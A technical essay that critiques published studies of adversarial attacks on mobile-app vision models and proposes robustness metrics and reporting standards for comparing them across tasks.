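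For the banknote reader, the paper reports a success rate 143.48% higher for the new attack than for the earlier one. That implies the earlier attack succeeded 23% of the time, which is impossible with 50 pictures because it would mean 11.5 successes. The 23% does match the 2021 study's average over ten other models. If the researchers used that average, the comparison doesn't show how the earlier attack performs on this app.

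The second Google Play collection contained 63,112 apps. It probably overlaps with the first, since five of the seven types of fine-tuned model appeared in exactly the same numbers in both studies. Their results therefore shouldn't count as two independent surveys of Android.

### Ten models on the iPhone

In their iPhone study, Hu and colleagues attacked ten Core ML models through rebuilt Android counterparts, which gave them closer access to the models than in these transfer attacks.

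The paper's introduction gives an average success rate of 75%, but its results table gives 70% for the iPhone models and 72% for the Android versions. The older method of attacking a public MobileNet or similar network had a 34% success rate on the eight models for which it was available. Attacking a rebuilt copy of the model instead roughly doubled that rate, to an average of 69% on the same eight.

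The number of images is also unclear, since the paper mentions both 10 and 20 per model. The rates almost certainly come from 10 images each, because each model's rate in the table is a multiple of 10%, and with 20 images some should have fallen in between, such as 65% or 75%. With 10 images, a rate of 70% has a standard error of 14 points. The team checked that the apps recognised the original images, which avoids the problem of clean errors in the 2021 study.

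Here, too, people judged whether the changes were visible, and the researchers chose the ε that made each attack perform best. On the iPhone, nine of the ten attacks had average success rates between 67% and 71%, while Clipping-Aware Noise averaged 84%. Its name suggests random noise adjusted to an exact size. If the team used it that way, an attack that uses no gradients beat every attack that does, and the high success rates may depend more on the size of the changes than on their direction.

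### Apple's own models in 2026

Agyemang and colleagues ran a much larger test on Apple's system models in August and September 2026. Their 221 entries are copies from different platforms, not 221 distinct models. The team could compare the output with the original one in 77,396 model runs.

The highest reported failure rate, 100%, comes from drastic changes to inputs rather than small changes to photographs. A pitch-detection model changed its answer every time the team applied an extreme value of −50, and an unidentified model did the same when they replaced all of its inputs with zeros or ones. A good model should often change its answer when its original input is gone. The 100% figure is also the worst result from many combinations of model and change, and a maximum of this kind tends to rise as more combinations are tested.

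The text attack is more realistic. Inserting invisible characters between letters changed an SMS filter's answer on 13 of 20 messages. Even if the messages were a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval would be about 43% to 82%. The same filter appeared in three places and gave identical results in each, so the extra copies add no evidence.

Image models were a small part of the tests. A style-transfer model produced the same output each time the team changed the brightness of a grey picture. The team treats this as a defect because the output differed greatly from the grey input at every brightness. None of the tests used gradients, so they don't show how any of Apple's vision models would respond to PGD.

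### One set of results, three failure rates

The studies can be summarised as follows:

| Study | Access | Budget | Result and unit | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Rebuilt app model | ε = 8, norm and step not stated | 56 of 100 models | Damage score above 0.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | Public original of the app's model | Differs by attack, 0.05 for L∞ PGD | 23% of attacked images, on average | Wrong label and no visible change |
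| Huang and Chen | Two-class substitute and class names | Chosen to avoid visible changes | 38 of 53 apps | Deceives the app, no minimum rate stated |
| Hu and colleagues | Rebuilt Android counterpart | Differs by attack, 8 for PGD with no norm stated | 70% of attacked images, on average | Wrong label and no easily visible change |
| Agyemang and colleagues | Ability to run the model | Preset changes, some replacing the whole input | Up to 100% of inputs for one model | Output differs from the original |

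The PGD results from the 2021 Android study and the iPhone study show how much the unit of counting matters. The table applies three rules to the same results:

| Rule | Android, L∞ PGD | iPhone, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of images fooled | 28% | 64% |
| Models fooled on more than 60% of images | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Models fooled on at least one image | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The iPhone paper reports an average of 67% for PGD, but its ten entries average 64%. The Android attack would have a model failure rate of 20% under Wu's threshold and 90% under the "at least one image" rule, although it fooled the models on barely a quarter of images. There could be a similar difference behind the "38 of 53" figure, since the paper states no minimum rate for counting a model as failed.

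### How far the figures apply to current phones

The 56% figure is for a selection of apps from June 2021. Developers have since gained access to newer compact networks, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but neither change by itself makes models safer. Recent designs such as SegFormer still fail under direct attack, and no study here reports that an app developer used adversarial training. Direct PGD would probably still break many current models, but the proportion could be well above or below 56%.

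The samples also exclude the models used in the most apps. Google's Mobile Vision models accounted for 182 of the 267 files in the 2021 study and 1,120 of the 1,345 in the 2022 study, and the researchers attacked none of them. Wu's team also left out the ByteDance and SenseTime models. A model failure rate counts each distinct model equally, even though a weakness in one widely used toolkit could affect far more people than failures in dozens of rarely used style filters.

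## Comparing robustness across tasks

Wu and colleagues fail any model whose damage score exceeds 0.6, but the score measures something different in each task. For a classifier, 0.6 means that 12 of 20 pictures change label. For a segmentation model with a 512×512 output, it means that about 157,000 pixels in one picture change label. For a super-resolution model, the score is 1 − SSIM, so 0.6 means that the SSIM between the clean and attacked outputs is 0.4. This score isn't a proportion, and it can exceed 1 because SSIM can be negative.

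Even when two scores both measure the share of outputs that change, one can reach 0.6 more easily than the other. Suppose an attack makes a model's output completely random. A ten-class classifier then changes its answer on about 90% of pictures and fails. A portrait model that labels each pixel "person" or "background" changes the labels of only about half the pixels, so it passes even though its output is also random.

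### The case for a single threshold

Wu's team designed its test for app stores, which receive far more apps than their staff can examine and can't rely on developers for help. A single rule needs no labelled pictures, runs without supervision and produces a list of models for someone to check. The team argues that a store should remove a lane-detection app if a small mark on the road can too easily change the lanes it shows. A crude score is good enough to find apps to consider for removal. Fixing one threshold in advance also stops the tester from picking whichever threshold makes the results for each task look best.

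The rule makes different mistakes in different tasks. It can flag a style filter when an attack only moves the brushstrokes, and pass a segmentation model when an attack makes it miss a small person. An app store that examined only the flagged models would spend much of its time on harmless changes to style filters' output.

A store could keep the automation and set a separate threshold for each task, such as the damage score that only 5% of the models for that task exceed when the pictures contain random noise of the same size as the attack. Each task would then have the same false alarm rate under noise, although failing would still not mean the same harm to the user across tasks.

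### Six measures and what they assume

Let Q(ε) be a model's quality score under attack at budget ε, with higher values better, and Q(0) its clean score. The simplest common scale is the share of clean quality that the model keeps:

R = Q(ε) / Q(0).

MLPerf Mobile's quality targets are ratios of this kind, and they have always varied by task. MLCommons asks segmentation models to keep 96% of the full-precision score, which is between its targets for detection and classification. Janapa Reddi and colleagues report that the first version required the detector to keep only 93%, or an mAP of 0.227 compared with 0.244 at full precision.

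For super-resolution, MLCommons sets a fixed PSNR target of 33 dB instead of a ratio. A ratio makes sense only if a score of zero means a worthless output and equal steps in the score matter equally, and decibels meet neither condition. An output that falls from 33 to 16.5 dB keeps half its PSNR, but its mean squared error is 45 times as large.

Many scores also stay above zero when the output is useless. The second measure therefore subtracts a floor F, the score of a trivial model that guesses or labels everything background:

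R_F = (Q(ε) − F) / (Q(0) − F).

Comparing results with R_F requires agreement on the trivial model that sets F. In super-resolution, F could be the score of a flat grey picture or that of ordinary bicubic enlargement, which give very different results. R_F can also be negative, because an attack can reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero, which is lower than the accuracy of random guessing.

A third approach measures the input instead of the output, using the smallest budget that makes each picture fail:

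ε* = min{‖δ‖ : the output for x + δ counts as a failure}.

The median of ε*, the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on a picture, is measured in pixel levels for every task, so testers can compare tasks without weighing accuracy against SSIM. They must still define failure for each task, and the attack must come close to the true minimum. Pictures that never fail in the tested range count as "above the maximum", and the median remains usable as long as more than half of the pictures do fail.

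The area under the budget curve summarises the whole range:

A = (1/ε_max) ∫ R_F(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

The normalized area under the curve of quality against attack budget gives every budget up to ε_max equal weight, so the choice of ε_max matters. A model that keeps full quality up to 2 levels and then drops to minimum quality has an area of 0.5 if the range ends at 4 levels, and 0.125 if it ends at 16.

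A fifth measure counts only the damage beyond what random noise of the same size causes:

E = (Q_noise(ε) − Q(ε)) / (Q(0) − F).

The noise has to match the attack in both maximum and root-mean-square size. Noise drawn uniformly from −8 to +8 has a root-mean-square size of 4.6 levels, whereas an attack that uses its whole budget reaches 8. Adding +8 or −8 to each value at random matches both. E isolates the effect of aiming the perturbation, but it makes a model that fails under noise alone look more robust than it is, so the noise score should be reported alongside E.

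The last measure is the share of pictures on which the attack makes the app do harm that it wouldn't have done otherwise:

H = (1/N) Σ 1[the app's response to x′ᵢ is harmful and its response to xᵢ is not].

H is the closest of the six measures to what users care about and the hardest to automate. It depends on the code around the model, as in the skin-cancer app that displayed "not recognised" as healthy skin. It also assumes the tester can say in advance which responses are harmful.

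### Four models, different rankings

All numbers in this table are illustrative. The L∞ budgets are in levels out of 255, and the ranks in brackets run from 1 (most robust) to 4 (least robust).

| | Plant classifier | Portrait cutout | Text enlarger | Obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | Accuracy | mIoU | SSIM | mAP |
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Floor | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
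| Noise, ε = 4 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Attack, ε = 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Attack, ε = 8 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Wu's damage score at ε = 4 | 0.62 (4) | 0.16 (2) | 0.52 (3) | 0.10 (1) |
| Share retained, R | 0.38 (4) | 0.56 (1) | 0.50 (2) | 0.40 (3) |
| Rescaled share, R_F | 0.29 (2) | 0.20 (4) | 0.25 (3) | 0.40 (1) |
| Median failing budget, ε* | 3 (3) | 2 (4) | 7 (1) | 3.5 (2) |
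| Area up to ε = 8, A | 0.39 (3) | 0.38 (4) | 0.43 (2) | 0.45 (1) |
| Damage beyond noise, E | 0.70 (3) | 0.78 (4) | 0.42 (1) | 0.50 (2) |
| Harmful responses, H | 15% (2) | 5% (1) | 25% (3) | 60% (4) |

Only the plant classifier fails the 0.6 rule. The portrait model passes easily because the person fills a fifth of the frame, so erasing almost all of the person relabels only 16% of the pixels. The portrait model also keeps the largest share of its clean score. But its score under attack is 0.50, and a model that labels everything background would score 0.40. Subtracting this floor moves the portrait model from first place to last.

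The text enlarger does much better on damage beyond noise than on the rescaled share. Noise alone accounts for 0.20 of the 0.45 it loses in SSIM. Its rescaled share depends heavily on the choice of floor. The table uses a flat grey picture as the floor, with an SSIM of 0.30. With bicubic enlargement as the floor, which has an SSIM of 0.75, R_F would be −2.

To estimate the area under the curve, the tester joins the three attack scores with straight lines. The detector's rescaled shares are 1, 0.40 and 0, so its area is (1 + 2 × 0.40 + 0)/4 = 0.45. Testing at more budgets would give a better estimate of the curve.

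The harm figures depend on how people use the apps. Users notice a spoiled portrait and take another, so few of these failures do harm. The obstacle detector scores best on three of the seven measures but worst on harm, because its users can't see the obstacles it misses. A developer choosing which of the four to fix first should start with the obstacle detector.

### What to hold equal and what to vary

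Differences in robustness between tasks mean little unless the attacks were allowed to change the images by comparable amounts. The perturbation limits must use the same norm and pixel scale. The input sizes must also match or, if they differ, the root-mean-square change per pixel value must be the same.

Comparisons across tasks should also account for the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while an attack that must erase every object from a detector's output has a much more demanding goal. A fairer comparison would measure whether each attack makes the app's main answer wrong.

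Each task needs its own loss. Using squared error for all of them, as Wu's team did, appears to treat the tasks equally but suits some better than others.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* argues that generic attacks are a fair way to test detectors because they work on every design without adaptation. This is reasonable for ranking detectors against each other, but it doesn't make their scores comparable with those of segmentation models, which the benchmark attacks with two methods built for dense predictions.

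Equal iteration counts don't make attacks equally strong either. Running 20 steps instead of 7 lowered the score of Mądry's CIFAR-10 classifier by only 4 points, while running 100 instead of 10 lowered a DDC-AT segmentation network's score by 18. A tester who ran ten steps on both would come close to the classifier's final score under PGD but far overestimate the segmentation network's. The number of steps needed can also depend on the loss, even when the step size is the same.

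When comparing two tasks, it is better to use the same stopping rule than the same number of attack steps. The tester can keep doubling the number of steps until the score changes by less than a chosen amount, such as 2% of the clean score, and then try a second attack in case the first is stuck. It is fine if the tasks end up with different numbers of steps, such as 20 and 300.

### One backbone under several heads

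Researchers can remove one source of differences by using the same backbone for several tasks. Each task then adds its own head, which turns the backbone's features into labels, masks or boxes. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, did this with eight ResNet50 backbones, one trained on labelled ImageNet images and seven on the same images without labels. They froze each backbone and trained heads for classification, segmentation and detection.

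Averaged over all attacks, the models lost 46% to 57% of their clean score on ImageNet, 73% to 78% in segmentation on Pascal VOC and 75% to 85% in detecting people on the INRIA dataset. Classification looks the most robust, but the team averaged over a different set of attacks in each task. The full results, in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, allow other comparisons. These are the scores in percent for one of the backbones, MoCoV3:

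| Task | Clean | Average over attacks | PGD | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet | 74.6 | 40.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Segmentation, VOC | 76.2 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 0.04 |
| Detection, INRIA | 87.4 | 18.4 | 79.8 | 2.0 |
| Detection, COCO | 40.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 |

The order reverses under PGD. The classifier is almost always wrong, while the INRIA detector keeps 91% of its clean score. The ImageNet average is high because it covers 34 attacks, including weak ones such as changing a single pixel, which left accuracy at 72.6%.

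The PGD column isn't a fair comparison either. The ImageNet figure is for 20 steps at ε = 1, presumably one level out of 255, and at a quarter of that budget accuracy was 42.4%. The team's table of budgets covers only the classification tests, not INRIA. On INRIA, the basic iterative method lowered mAP to 26.7%. It is nearly the same algorithm as PGD, so the 53-point gap between their results probably comes from their settings.

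The most damaging attacks reduce scores to almost zero in three of the four rows. In classification and segmentation, however, these attacks search for a successful perturbation without a fixed limit on its size, so a near-zero score is hard to interpret unless the perturbation size is reported with it.

Çağatan and colleagues found that the choice of backbone mattered less in segmentation than in classification, and suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation head. Their averages are weak evidence for this. On VOC, two of the seven attacks reduced every model to below 0.6% mIoU and a third lowered mIoU by at most about 5 points, so these three attacks could show little difference between backbones. Under each of the other four, the backbone trained with labels did worst, but on Cityscapes the same type of backbone lost the least on average.

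For attacks computed separately for each picture, the study also found that the loss on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the loss on other classification datasets when the backbone stayed frozen, and 0.12 after fine-tuning. Both figures are rough because they come from only eight backbones, but they give a developer who fine-tunes a public network little reason to rely on that network's published robustness.

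### The same perturbation in two tasks

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues controlled perturbation size more tightly in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They trained a classification head and a segmentation head on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S, a vision transformer with 21 million parameters. They compared attacks at a PSNR of 40 dB, which means pixel values typically changed by 2.55 levels on the 0–255 scale. Each attack used 50 steps of PGD.

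Some of the attacks used the loss of one head. Others ignored the heads and pushed the backbone's features away from their clean values by minimising

cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ),

where f(x) is the list of features, μ is their average over training pictures and cos is the cosine similarity. The published algorithm starts from the original picture, where the gradient is zero, so a reimplementation needs a random start, as in super-resolution.

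A vision transformer produces one set of features for the whole picture and another for each patch, and the team attacked them separately and together. These are the results on VOC:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Classification loss | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Whole-picture features | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Patch features | 0.1% | 11.6% |
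| Both kinds of features | 2.0% | 13.3% |

An attacker who knows only the backbone can thus do almost as much damage as one who knows the head. If an app uses one backbone for several functions, a single altered picture may break them all. But while the attack on classification also ruined most of the segmentation, the attack on segmentation left 40.6% of the classifications correct.

The team expresses this as relative efficiency, the damage from one attack divided by the damage from the attack designed for the task:

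η = 100 × (Q_attack − Q_clean) / (Q_designed − Q_clean).

For the segmentation attack on the classifier, η = 100 × (40.6 − 96.3)/(0 − 96.3) = 58%. In the other direction it is 85%. This scale resembles the rescaled share R_F, but its lower end comes from a real attack instead of a trivial model, so the scale is only as good as that attack. On the larger ViT-B, η came to 102% because disturbing the patch features reduced mIoU to 7.5%, while the segmentation attack, which was supposed to mark the worst case, reduced it only to 8.9%.

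Segmentation keeps 14% of its clean score under the patch attack and classification keeps about 0.1%, but this doesn't mean segmentation is more robust. A model that labels every VOC pixel as background would score about 3.5% mIoU, and some of the 11.6% mIoU that remains under attack may come from large areas of background that the attack didn't affect.

Image search was no more robust than the other two tasks. On a set of photographs of Oxford buildings, the feature attack lowered the ViT-S backbone's retrieval score (mean average precision) from 82.1% to 0.6% on the easiest queries.

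Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy on adversarial images computed on the public version from 0.2% to 92.4%, measured on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This was a transfer attack, so the result doesn't show how well the fine-tuned network would resist an attack that uses its own gradients.

Defences also need testing on each task. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2024) evaluates adversarial fine-tuning methods that other researchers had tested only on classification. On other tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation, these methods made the models significantly worse both with and without an attack.

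### What to report

Every failure rate needs an interval. For a share p of n pictures or models, the Wilson interval works even when n is small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If none of 20 pictures fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still reaches 16%. If 5 of 8 super-resolution models fail, it runs from 31% to 86%. Scores such as mIoU and mAP have no simple formula for this interval. The tester can instead resample the test pictures at random with replacement a thousand times, recompute the score each time and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. The tester should resample whole pictures, not single pixels or boxes.

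An overall failure rate across several tasks depends on how many models come from each task. Suppose 80% of style filters and 40% of classifiers fail. A collection of 80 filters and 20 classifiers then has a failure rate of 72%, while a collection of 20 filters and 80 classifiers has a rate of 48%, even though the rate for each task is the same in both. Reports should therefore give results for each task before any total.

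A robustness score should be reported with the attack settings used to measure it. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes some of these settings in the metric's name. For example, ℓ∞-ReM with a superscript 8 and a subscript 20 is the worst score under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. A full report also needs to state the loss, the step size and the choice of attacks, which the name leaves out.

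For one model, the tester should report:

- the app and model version, the numerical precision, and whether the final images also fooled the shipped file
- the clean score, the floor and the score under noise of the same size
- the norm, pixel scale, input size, budget, loss, step size, starting point and number of restarts
- the score after the last doubling of the steps, and the score under a second attack
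- the quality curve over several budgets and the median failing budget
- the definition of failure, the number of pictures and the 95% interval
- what the app shows the user when the model fails

For a population of models, the report should add:

- where the apps came from, how the tester chose the models, and how many dropped out at each stage, including those that the tester couldn't rebuild
- how many models share a design or a developer, with intervals that redraw whole families instead of single models
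- for each task, the number of models tested, the number that failed and the interval
- the same counts at a second threshold and under noise alone
- any total last, with the weight of each task and the reason for it, such as the number of models or the number of installations
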